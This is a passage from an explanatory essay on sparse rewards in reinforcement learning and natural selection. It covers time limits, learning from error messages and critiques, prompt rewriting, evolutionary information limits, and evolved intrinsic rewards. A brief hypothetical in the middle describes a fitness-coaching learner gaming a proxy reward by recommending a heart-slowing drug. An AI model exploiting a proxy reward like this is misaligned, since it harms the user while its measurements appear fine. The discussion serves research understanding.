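Resets, however, are a design choice that makes rewards more frequent. Few real environments return to a convenient starting state after every failure, so rewards are less sparse in some benchmarks than in the problems they represent.

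### Time limits

Engineers usually stop an attempt that runs too long and start a new one. Many benchmarks treat the time limit as part of the task, along with the goal and the reward. Vasan and colleagues tested how much the time limit matters.

In the simulated arm and cup tasks, how often the untrained policy hit the goal over 20,000 steps depended heavily on the limit. The same algorithm then trained under different limits, with 30 runs for each, and learned better under the limits that had produced more chance hits.

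If the time limit is too short, the arm has no time to reach the target, but if it is too long, the arm may spend most of the 20,000 steps in a position from which random movements won't reach the target, when a reset would have let it try again.

The same thing happened on a real robot arm that had to bring its camera close to a bean bag on a table. Over 20,000 steps of random movement, it reached the bean bag an average of 12.6 times with a time limit of 3 seconds, 13.0 times with 6 seconds and 7.8 times with 30 seconds. By the researchers' threshold of ten hits, the task is learnable at 6 seconds and doubtful at 30, although the arm, goal and reward are the same. Each average comes from only five runs, and the researchers didn't compare limits on any other robot. The limit may also affect learning in other ways, such as by changing how many different starting positions the learner sees,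 so chance hits may not explain the whole effect.

Vasan and colleagues conclude that the time limit is part of the solution and that a learning system could adjust it itself. This is possible because, in their minimum-time formulation, only reaching the goal ends the episode. If time runs out, the arm moves to a new starting position, but the goal stays in place and the learner keeps losing a point per step.

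For example, take a limit of 100 steps and a reset that costs another 20. A learner that runs out of time three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of −385, because all the wasted steps count. The designer can therefore try different limits without making slow behaviour look better than it is. (A learner might occasionally gain by waiting for a reset that puts it closer to the goal, but it pays for both the wait and the reset.)

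The time limit does affect the objective in the more common arrangement, where running out of time ends the episode. If the agent loses 1 point per step and the episode stops after 100 steps, a hopeless attempt loses 100 points, the same as one that would have succeeded at step 101.

### What a pass/fail grader throws away

Starting points, resets and time limits affect how often a learner succeeds. The grader determines how much it can learn when it fails.

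When a language model writes a program that doesn't work, the computer usually returns some explanation. It might report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. A pass/fail grader reduces all of this to a zero, the same score it gives meaningless text.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, uses only that number. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt. It then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in above-average attempts more likely and every token in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail, none is above or below average, and the model learns nothing. When a model can solve a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time.

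Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained models on the error messages as well. After a failed attempt, their method gives the model the problem again together with the error message. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the model gets that solution too. It doesn't write a new program at this point. Instead, the method takes the failed program and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had seen the feedback beforehand. The credit for a token is

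log [ p(token | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | problem, earlier tokens) ]

A negative number means the token looks like a mistake in hindsight. Training then moves the model's ordinary predictions towards the ones it makes when given the feedback.

In one example, the model was asked to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. It wrote a correct one, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model changed its probabilities mainly where the program sets the end of the range. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the program by the same rule, including the ones that were fine.

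The main test used 131 recent programming contest problems and a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, which solved 27.9% of them before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2%. The new method reached 48.8% and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts.

The improvement could come from the additional information or from giving each token its own credit. To separate the two, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the credits over each attempt, so that every token got the same amount, as in GRPO. The method still did better than GRPO, but by a smaller margin. Process rewards, which grade the intermediate steps of an answer, also give finer credit.

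But the error messages account for only part of the gain. With messages alone, the model reached 39.9% after 60 training steps, about as good as GRPO. With its own successful solutions alone it reached 42.6%, and adding the messages raised that by nearly six points, to 48.3%. A pass/fail grader is enough to identify the successful solutions, so GRPO was making poor use of the information that pass/fail grading already provided.

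They matter more when the model has no successful attempts to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems, each of which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Pass/fail training can't begin on such a problem until the model has solved it once. Their method can learn from the failures, and it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts by the untrained model.

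A third approach kept recent error messages in the model's prompt without changing the model itself, and it found a solution in only 35.6% of cases. Although it had access to the same kind of information, it did no better than blind repetition, possibly because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Some models are also too weak to benefit from the new method, which did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Whether a grader discards anything useful therefore depends on the learner, as the other kinds of sparsity do. An error message is of little use to a model that can't work out what went wrong.

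### Criticism in words

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a learner using criticism written by another model. The learner answers a question, reads the criticism and tries again. It gets no criticism in the final test, so the training has to improve its first answers. One method trains the learner to give the improved second answer straight away, and the other trains it to predict the criticism.

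The tasks included logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The learner solved 5.8% of these before training and 37.3% after GRPO. It solved 80.2% after learning from its second answers and 88.0% after learning to predict the criticism. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On a standard set of 500 problems, the learner scored 52.6% after one training run with GRPO, compared with 54.8% and 56.7% after the new methods.

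To test whether the content of the criticism mattered, Song and colleagues replaced it with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct, and left the rest of the method unchanged. Learning from second answers worked less well with this one bit of feedback than with the full criticism.

However, the model that wrote the criticism had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner. It could recognise mistakes that the learner couldn't avoid, so some of the improvement probably comes from the larger model's knowledge. By contrast, the computer produces a compiler's error message anyway, and the grader then discards it.

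The learner also has to be trained in the right way to benefit from the criticism. When it received criticism but was trained with ordinary GRPO over both answers, its first answers to the logic puzzles were correct 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than with no criticism. It had no particular incentive to improve its first answer if the criticism could help it correct the second.

### Rewriting the instructions

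A model can also improve without any change to its parameters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewrites a language model's instructions. The method runs the model on a few examples and collects its reasoning, its score and any text the grader produced while scoring, such as compiler errors. A language model reads this and proposes new instructions. If they raise the score on those examples, the method adds them to a pool and tests them on a larger set.

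On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, the average score was 45.2 at the start, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. But GRPO solved more of the problems from a mathematics competition, 38% against GEPA's 32%.

This comparison isolates the effect of feedback less well than the one in which Song and colleagues replaced the criticism, because GRPO also changes the model's parameters, while GEPA changes only its instructions. Writing good instructions may be a quicker way to adapt a model to a task, whatever feedback is available.

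About half of GEPA's gain also depends on how it chooses which instructions to improve next. It keeps each set of instructions that has the best score on at least one example, unless another set does at least as well on every example, and picks among them at random. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version that always worked on the set with the best average score. On four of the tasks, this version gained 6.1 points over the starting instructions, while the full method gained 12.4.

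An average score doesn't show which examples a set of instructions handles well. Instructions with a mediocre average may be the only ones that solve a particular kind of problem, and GEPA can build on them. So GEPA benefits from keeping the score for each example, where other methods keep only the average, as well as from reading the text.

### Observations are not evaluations

None of this text is a reward, though. A division by zero is bad only because someone wants the program to run, and a room at 19 degrees is neither too warm nor too cold until someone says what temperature they want. Observations may be plentiful, but someone or something has to judge which of them are good, and those judgments may be rare.

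The experiments with text partly support this objection. GEPA keeps new instructions only if a numerical score improves, and it uses most of its attempts to score candidates. Song and colleagues' learner gets a reward for its answers as well as criticism. Hübotter and colleagues' method doesn't need a number to calculate the credit for each token, but it depends on tests that people wrote and on a prompt to solve the problem correctly. The model learned what a correct program looks like in its earlier training.

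A designer may have good reasons to discard the information in feedback. Hübotter and colleagues point out that their credits are biased, since they reflect how the model interprets the feedback and not how often its programs pass. If a message is misleading, the model may learn the wrong lesson or nothing at all. A pass/fail reward is crude, but it measures what the designer asked for. With their smallest Qwen3 model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, combining credit from the feedback with credit from the pass/fail reward worked much better than using the feedback alone.

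The objection is right that someone has to set a task's goal, but feedback about that goal doesn't have to be sparse. A programmer can write the tests once, and every failed program then produces a message that depends on what was wrong with it. Someone also set the goal of a password system, but the system rejects every wrong password in the same way. A pass/fail grader gives zero to both the failed program and the wrong password. Replacing it with a more detailed grader would help only with the program, because a wrong password produces no information beyond the fact that it is wrong.

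Silver and Sutton accept that someone has to choose the goal, and they suggest how a learner could still get frequent rewards. A user would state a broad aim, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward by combining measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user would occasionally report how satisfied she was, and the system would use her answers to correct which measurements it chose.

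They want the evaluations to come after the results are known. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can only reward what she already thinks is good, so a learner can't discover good recipes that she would underrate. Someone who has eaten the cake can say whether it tasted good, even if the recipe looked absurd.

This proposal includes no experiments, and it would still need rare evaluations. A watch can measure the user's heart rate every second, but she may need a month or two to tell whether she is fitter. Until then, the learner's frequent rewards depend on the network's estimate of which measurements matter. If the network gives too much weight to a low resting heart rate, for example, the learner could earn high rewards by recommending a drug that slows the heart. The measurements would look fine, and only the user's own report would reveal the mistake.

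## How much feedback natural selection gives

Nobody chose the starting points, time limits or grader for natural selection. Genes that help organisms leave more offspring become common. Biologists usually measure an organism's reproductive success, or *fitness*, by counting its offspring. This count is poor feedback on a single life because it comes late, combines the effects of every organ and decision, and depends heavily on luck.

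Suppose that one variant of a gene raises the average number of offspring from 2 to 2.02, and that the number of offspring per individual follows a Poisson distribution. An observer would have to count the offspring of about 40,000 carriers and 40,000 non-carriers before the difference was twice its standard error.

But the variant can spread without anyone detecting the difference. In a large population, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by an average of 1% per generation, so carriers go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. Luck matters most while the variant is rare. If it starts in a single individual, it has only about a 2% chance of spreading.

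Natural selection changes the mix of genes in a population, while each organism's own genes stay the same until it dies. The mix is therefore the counterpart of the policy in reinforcement learning, and each life is one attempt. Many attempts go on at once, and some end early. For example, an embryo with a fatal defect may die within days.

### The one-bit limit

In the simplest case, organisms copy themselves without sex, each has two offspring, and half of all offspring survive. A genotype (a complete set of genes) can then at most double its share of the population in one generation, which happens if all its copies survive. If it starts as one in 2²⁰, it needs at least 20 generations to take over. Picking one item out of 2²⁰ takes 20 bits, so selection supplies at most one bit per generation. If each parent has eight offspring and one in eight survives, the limit is three bits.

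In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) reached a similar limit by a different method. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance, and related it to the cost of selection.

Suppose a gene variant has frequency p and gives its carriers an advantage s. Average fitness is then lower by s(1 − p) than if everyone had the variant. Geneticists call this shortfall the *load*. The variant spreads at the rate dp/dt = sp(1 − p), so if it starts at frequency p₀, the load summed over its whole rise is

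∫ s(1 − p) dt = ∫ dp/p = ln(1/p₀)

The total load is the same whatever the advantage s, because a larger advantage makes the load heavier but shortens the time it lasts. Haldane had already shown that the number of selective deaths needed to establish a variant doesn't depend on the strength of selection. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura recognised that the total load is exactly the information gained. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and a variant that starts as one copy in a million yields about 20 bits.

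Kimura took the load to be 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to about 0.29 bits. He estimated that the ancestors of the higher animals have accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits, or about 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. The estimate is rough because the 0.199 figure comes from a theoretical principle about minimising the load.

The number of bits also depends on what they measure. The 20 bits measure how unlikely it was that a variant with one copy in a million would take over by chance. Someone who knows there are only two variants needs just one bit to learn which one took over.

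*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* adds that Kimura's relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when sex recombines the genes of two parents. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit that he derived in 1995 and that he believes applies with or without sex. If each pair has N offspring on average, the limit is about

log₂(N/2) bits per generation

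With four offspring per pair, natural selection can provide at most one bit of information per generation. With a fish that lays two million eggs, it could provide about 20 bits, but only if genes determined which eggs survived, and most eggs probably die for other reasons.

Worden counts only information that appears in the bodies and behaviour of a species. A species with only blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. He accepts that his derivation isn't rigorous and allows for temporary exceptions, such as a descendant of moles that regains working eyes because its genes still contain the instructions for them.

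The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argues that a mammalian gene pool gains at most one bit per generation, and that most selection pressure goes into removing copying errors. If the limit is right, a species gets about as much feedback in a generation as the firm that learns only whether it went bankrupt.

### What recombination changes

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which sexual populations gain information far faster. As Worden describes it, each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives.

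If each of a genome's G positions starts out good or bad at random, the average genome has G/2 good ones, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the fitter half of a bell curve raises its average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so fitness rises by about 0.4√G. For a genome of 10⁸ positions, that is about 4,000 more good positions in one generation.

Without sexual reproduction, adaptation soon slows. Each survivor's offspring are copies of it, so the number of distinct founding genomes halves every generation. In a population that starts with 1,000 individuals, nearly all descend from the best founder after ten generations, and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that a population with mutation alone gains up to roughly one bit per generation.

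Recombination maintains variation. One child may get mostly good positions from both parents and another mostly bad ones. The children therefore differ about as much as the original population did, and selection can raise the average by a similar amount again. If recombination is thorough and the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance, nearly all G positions become good in about 2√G generations. For 10⁸ positions that is 20,000 generations, compared with 50 million if selection corrected the bad half one position per generation.

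Some of the disagreement is about units. In the first generation, the share of good positions rises only from 50% to 50.004%. This rise amounts to about half a bit across the whole genome when measured by how unlikely the new frequencies are by chance, so it stays within the older limit. Later gains contribute more bits. Going from random positions to all good ones amounts to 10⁸ bits, an average of about 5,000 bits per generation over 20,000 generations.

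Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit that leaves room for such a rate. They start from the variation in fitness within the population,

C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the frequency of each genotype and w its fitness relative to the average. If half the population dies childless and the other half has twice the average number of offspring, C is one bit. The information that the population gains in a generation can't exceed N times C, where N is the number of individuals, or 2N times C if selection acts on both parents of each child. For a thousand asexual individuals with C at one bit, the ceiling is a thousand bits.

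Very strong selection gains far less than this ceiling. In the extreme case, where only the carriers of one variant reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation and the population gains one bit per unit of C. With weak selection, it can gain up to N bits per unit, because chance already moves gene frequencies up and down and selection only has to bias where they end up. Hledík and colleagues say earlier results gave much stricter limits because they left out chance.

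They also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes that recombined freely. The better variant of each gene raised fitness by 1%. Once the population reached a steady state, selection maintained 88 bits of information against mutation, at a cost C of only 0.0012 bits per generation. Each gene contributed 0.088 bits, which means its better variant was present about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time without selection.

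So the one-bit limit applies to strong selection on whole genotypes, not to natural selection in general. A sexual population under weak selection on many genes can do much better. But this simulation shares an important assumption with MacKay's model, that each gene helps a little regardless of which other genes are present.

### When genes have to fit together

Worden calls that assumption absurd. How a protein folds isn't a sum of contributions from its parts, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works. He argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, so if any term is zero, fitness is zero.

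Multiplying contributions to fitness instead of adding them barely affects MacKay's result. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the fitter half of the population consists of the same individuals either way, and fitness is a product in the simulation by Hledík and colleagues. Zeros in the product do weaken the result. Selection can improve a half-working enzyme if it gives half the benefit, but if only a perfect one gives any benefit, selection has nothing to favour until one appears.

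In Worden's example, a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. If all 40 bits had to arise together, about one individual in 10¹² would have them by chance, and the organ would almost certainly never evolve. If it can evolve in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%, then one individual in 16 has the first stage by chance. Carriers become half the population in about 130 generations, and the next stage can begin. The whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation. Worden uses the example to show how slow evolution is, but it also shows how much the organ's evolution depends on whether each stage raises fitness.

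Interactions between genes can stop evolution even when every change affects fitness. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a standard model, the NK model, in which a population starts with a random genome and beneficial mutations take over one at a time. If genes don't interact, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changes at about three-quarters of the positions. If every gene affects the value of every other, a genome of five million positions stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations.

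At that point every possible single change makes the organism worse. Counting the positions at which selection resists change would give ten million bits for this genome, although nearly all of it is still the random sequence it started with. Fitness distinguishes better from worse at every step, but it doesn't show where better genomes lie further off, so the population gets stuck on one of the minor peaks that worried other researchers more than they worried Minsky.

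### One right combination in a million

The worst case for natural selection is a combination of genes that improves fitness only when it is complete. Hinton and Nowlan simulated this case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Their organisms have a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. The network improves fitness only if all 20 connections are right, which is true of only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns.

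A gene can specify that its connection is present, absent, or left to learning. A connection left to learning has a switch. During its life the organism tries random settings of its switches, and if it finds the right network, it keeps those settings. Its offspring inherit the same undecided genes but not the settings, so they have to learn them again.

An organism with even one wrong fixed gene never finds the right network. If its fixed genes are all correct and it has 1,000 trials, it has about a 3% chance of finding the network with 15 switches and about a 62% chance with ten. With five switches it succeeds almost certainly, after 32 trials on average. Among these organisms, those with more correct genes therefore tend to succeed more often and sooner. In the simulation, organisms that succeed earlier have higher fitness, so selection can favour those with more correct genes.

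Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. In the commentary *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), Houghton argues that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

In the simulation, learning organisms solved the problem after far fewer than a million had lived, while organisms that couldn't learn never solved it. Learning helped because an organism can make many trials in one life, and trying a switch setting is much easier than growing a new organism. A single trial is no more likely to succeed than a new organism whose genes are all set by coin tosses. If half of all genes start undecided, a quarter correct and a quarter wrong, a random trial by a random organism gets each connection right with probability ¼ + ½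 × ½ = ½, and all 20 right with probability 2⁻²⁰.

Without learning, finding the right combination once isn't enough either, because sex breaks it up. If an organism with all 20 correct genes mates with one that has ten, and each gene comes from either parent at random, only about one child in a thousand inherits the full set. This shuffling speeds up evolution in MacKay's model but prevents it here, because a child with 19 correct genes is no better off than one with none. With learning, such a child can still do well if its remaining gene is undecided.

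In the simulation, learning turns the single spike of fitness into a slope only because the organism can recognise the right network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can start, so something inside the organism must already supply a signal that fitness supplies only much later. The simulation therefore doesn't show that evolution can work from an all-or-nothing reward alone.

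They also call their case extreme and unrealistic, and say the effect is of little interest if natural problems mostly offer gradual improvements. But they argue that evolution's success does not prove that improvements would be gradual without learning, since learning may be what makes them gradual.

### Programs that evolved logic functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied a case in which simpler abilities are rewarded. Their organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some evolved the ability to perform complex logic functions, which require many instructions to work together.

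In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, populations of programs often evolved complex functions, provided that selection also favoured simpler ones. The complex functions built on simpler functions that had evolved earlier. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, because earlier selection had already assembled most of the parts.

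No particular simpler function was essential, so different populations could evolve the complex one in different ways. The result therefore depends less on prior knowledge of the solution than the laser experiments did, because there Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the exact step that every solution had to include. Rewarding a range of simple abilities may be enough, even if nobody knows which will be useful.

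Still, logic functions bring an advantage only because the experimenters decided they would. Copying and competition alone produce selection, but the rewards for simple functions are a choice about the set-up, like the tame deer in the hunting task. The experiment shows that selection can build complex abilities when partial ones are useful. Whether partial abilities are useful in nature varies from one organ to the next. A crude eye that can only tell light from dark still helps an animal avoid a shadow, but half of a two-part toxin may be useless unless it already does some other job.

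### Is fitness a reward at all?

A reward function specifies what counts as success before the learner acts. Fitness seems different, because biologists calculate it from how well each type reproduces in a particular environment. It measures how strongly selection favours a type there, and nothing in the process aims at it.

Some bacteria make a toxin that kills sensitive strains. A resistant strain that uses no energy on making the toxin can outgrow the toxin-making strain, and a sensitive strain that uses no energy on resistance either can outgrow the resistant one. The toxin then becomes useful again. Because selection alternates between favouring and disfavouring toxin production, no fixed list of rewarded traits describes it.

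When a Go program plays against copies of itself, a tactic that wins early in training may lose later, but the program is still rewarded for winning. A defender of the analogy can reply that the bacteria's tactics likewise change while the advantage of leaving more descendants stays. But the rules of Go define a win independently of what the players have learned, whereas "leaving more descendants than the others" mostly restates what it means for a type to become more common.

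The mathematics supports part of the analogy. If a type has frequency x and fitness w, and the population's average fitness is w̄, selection changes its frequency by

Δx = x(w/w̄ − 1)

Types with above-average fitness become more common, and those below average become rarer. GRPO works very similarly, comparing each attempt with the average of its group. If each type's fitness stays constant, average fitness rises until the fittest type takes over, as if the population were maximising a reward. If fitness depends on which other types are present, as with the bacteria, the mix of types can cycle and average fitness can fall.

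Evolution's lack of a target matters less for sparsity than for questions about what evolution is "for". The limit found by Hledík and colleagues depends on how much fitness varies within each generation, whether or not the same types have the advantage in the next. A changing environment can make old information useless without making current feedback sparser.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, go further and argue that evolution works without a single reward to maximise. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce, and many different organisms meet this minimal criterion in different ways. The paper responds to Abel and colleagues (2024), who identified three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning: the field models environments carefully but has no good account of what an agent is, it treats learning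 as a search for a solution, and it assumes that maximising a single reward can express any goal.

On this view, abilities such as flight, sight and hearing can all improve without a separate objective for each. New species also avoid competition by finding unoccupied ways of living, so evolution keeps producing variety instead of settling on one best design. Hamidi and Deacon don't claim this is always better than a directed search, which may be quicker when a good model of the world is available and solutions are easy to check.

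Their account explains the variety of life better than the idea of a single reward does. But a minimal criterion leaves out much of what selection responds to. A variant that raises the average number of offspring from 2 to 2.02 spreads even if all its carriers and all their rivals survive and reproduce. If selection only distinguished organisms that reproduce from those that don't, it would not favor this variant.

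Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. Engineers choose them for artificial learners, while evolution produced the drives and pleasures that guide an animal's learning during its lifetime. Natural selection therefore acts on reward functions, as well as on bodies and behaviour, according to how they affect fitness.

### What remains of the claim

The claim that evolution worked from sparse reward is correct about individual lives. An animal's reproductive success is a late, noisy total that doesn't separate the contribution of the lens from that of the retina, or of any other feature. Selection can act on a particular gene's own effect only because the gene occurs in many bodies alongside different genes, whose effects average out over generations.

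The claim fails for populations, where selection can respond to differences of 1% or less in a thousand genes at the same time. This feedback is delayed and noisy, but it isn't sparse like a combination lock's. Selection never found the answer in the simulation of 20 genes without learning, where the reward was all-or-nothing.

Evolution is weak evidence that a learner can reach a complex goal when it is rewarded only for the finished result, but better evidence that a very large number of attempts can make up for poor feedback on each one. In a population of a million, a variant with a 1% advantage takes more than 900 million lives to spread from 1% to 99% of the population, though those lives also test every other variant.

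## Frequent inner rewards in the service of rare outcomes

During their lives, animals learn from hunger, pain, pleasure and curiosity, which they feel many times a day, and not directly from fitness. A fox that raises five cubs instead of four, for example, never finds out that this was a good result.

Some of these inner rewards have no obvious connection with survival. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Evolution probably built in the appeal of exploring. One influential theory implied instead that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food, but children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that connection. The appeal of exploring also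 doesn't fade when it stops leading to food, as a learned reward would.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues treat the origin of such rewards as a search problem. They take a learner A, a set of reward functions R that it could be born with, and a range of environments that it could be born into. To test a reward function r, they draw an environment M at random, let the learner live a whole life there while it learns from r, and then score the life by its fitness F. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

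r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ], with M drawn from P and h from ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here P is the distribution of environments, and h is the full history of one life. The learner never uses F, which only determines the reward function that the search selects.

One candidate in the set rewards fitness itself, for example with 1 point for the birth of a child and 0 for everything else. The optimal reward function therefore can't do worse than this one, and it can do better only because the learner has limits. With enough time, full information and an unchanging environment, a suitable learner rewarded for fitness would eventually find the policy with the highest fitness. But real lives are short, and mistakes made while learning affect fitness too.

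Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best to care only about the number of their descendants. For anyone without that understanding, also caring about intermediate things such as eating and sex has evolutionary value.

### The boxes experiment

The first test takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes sit in two of the corners for the learner's whole life. When the learner opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food inside escapes unless the learner eats it during that one step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and satisfies the learner's hunger for one step.

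The learner keeps a table of Q-values, like the one in the corridor with the constant penalty. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes but not on the learner's location. Such a reward could make it worthwhile to open boxes in general, but the learner had to find out for itself where they were.

In one condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food at all in the first half. The best reward functions for the two conditions were:

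| What the learner experiences | Food throughout life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
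| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food is always available, the best reward function gives 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, before the learner has eaten anything. When food comes late, opening a box gives −0.01, while every other step taken hungry gives −0.05, so the learner still favors opening boxes over any other action. It spends the first half of its life running between empty boxes, and by the time food appears, it has already learned how to get to it.

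The best reward based on fitness alone gives this learner much less information. It is 0.5 for a meal and −0.01 for any hungry step, so every action gets the same reward for the first 10,000 steps. The reward is therefore sparse, although it is never zero.

The best reward is also higher for a meal when the other box is open. This encourages the learner to go back and forth between the boxes, which in most layouts takes less than the ten steps an open box takes, on average, to close. A learner with the best fitness-based reward mostly stays beside one box and waits.

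In both conditions, the overall best reward led to more food than the best fitness-based reward, and to far more than the simplest fitness-based kind, which gives zero reward for hungry steps. The small penalty for hunger presumably helps because it makes untried actions look better than tried ones, which is the reason Koenig and Simmons gave.

Rewarding the learner for opening boxes can also go wrong. Some of the 54,000 reward functions made it keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it then spent too little time eating. As a rough calculation, suppose that opening a box earns 1 point, an ordinary step earns nothing, and the learner can reach a new box every eight steps. Stopping to eat delays every later opening by one step. At the learner's discount factor of 0.99, that delay reduces the value of those openings by about 0.12 points, so if a meal earns less than that, the learner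 gets more reward by leaving the food in the box.

The good balance in the table came from large-scale trial and error. Testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments each, for 10,000 steps at a time, takes 108 billion steps, and Singh and colleagues also varied the learner's settings. The learner got frequent, helpful rewards because the search had already run a huge number of simulated lives, each scored only by the total amount of food.

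A better search method can make good inner rewards easier to find. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used a similar grid in which the learner has to drink before it can eat. He evolved small programs that compute rewards, and the best of them led to more food than the best reward from an earlier exhaustive search. Adding up to four irrelevant inputs slowed the evolution relatively little. Niekum calls these early results, and the grid is tiny.

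### A bird that forgets where it has looked

In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the learner a limitation that more time would not remove. The learner is a bird on a 3-by-3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. It plans carefully, but it assumes that only what it sees now matters, so it can't use the fact that it has just found a corridor empty.

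When its only reward was for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps. After its first worm, its model of the world predicted food in the same place. But no worm could appear there until the bird had eaten one somewhere else, so the bird got stuck. A bird that moved completely at random ate about 61 worms.

The candidate rewards in this experiment were weighted sums of two parts. One part paid 1 point for having just eaten. The other paid

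1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best combination gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, and it produced 409 worms. The bird's model was as wrong as before, but the reward for novelty kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

This learner needs the extra reward throughout its life. Some added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and their influence disappears as learning goes on, but here the learner needed a different policy from the one that was best under the original reward. The experiment is an extreme case, since a bird with a little memory would have done well without the bonus. Singh and colleagues also chose novelty as a candidate because they expected it to help, so their search found only the right weight for it.

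They still support Sutton and Barto's advice that a designer should use rewards to tell a robot what to achieve, not how. People who guess at useful subgoals often get a learner that achieves only those subgoals. The experiments show only that some rewards for intermediate steps work much better than a reward for the outcome, and that an extensive search can find them.

### A slow signal that corrects fast ones

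Branwen generalises this arrangement in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that many systems learn on two levels. The outer level uses a signal such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive success, which is slow and wasteful but measures what matters. The inner level learns quickly from signals that may be biased. The outer level corrects the inner one by removing individuals whose inner signals have misled them too badly, as bankruptcy removes firms. He quotes the psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

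The division of labour makes sense because one life provides very little information for selection, while an animal with good inner rewards can learn thousands of things from them before it dies.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with two such levels that learned to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player makes thousands of decisions during the game, compared with 200 in Karpathy's Pong.

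The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each program had its own internal reward, which turned these points into rewards by a rule w. On the inner level, the program learned a policy π by ordinary reinforcement learning, and on the outer level the system adjusted w to produce more wins:

inner level: choose π to maximise E[ Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

outer level: choose w to maximise P(the program's team wins)

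Here ρₜ stands for the points at step t. Thirty programs trained with and against one another. The system occasionally replaced a weak program, including its reward rule, with a slightly altered copy of a better one. It tended to match programs of similar skill, so the results were uncertain and therefore informative.

A program that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. One with rewards the researchers tuned by hand improved but levelled off below the full system. The full system beat strong human players on maps that neither side had seen. A team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two programs. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of programs for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games.

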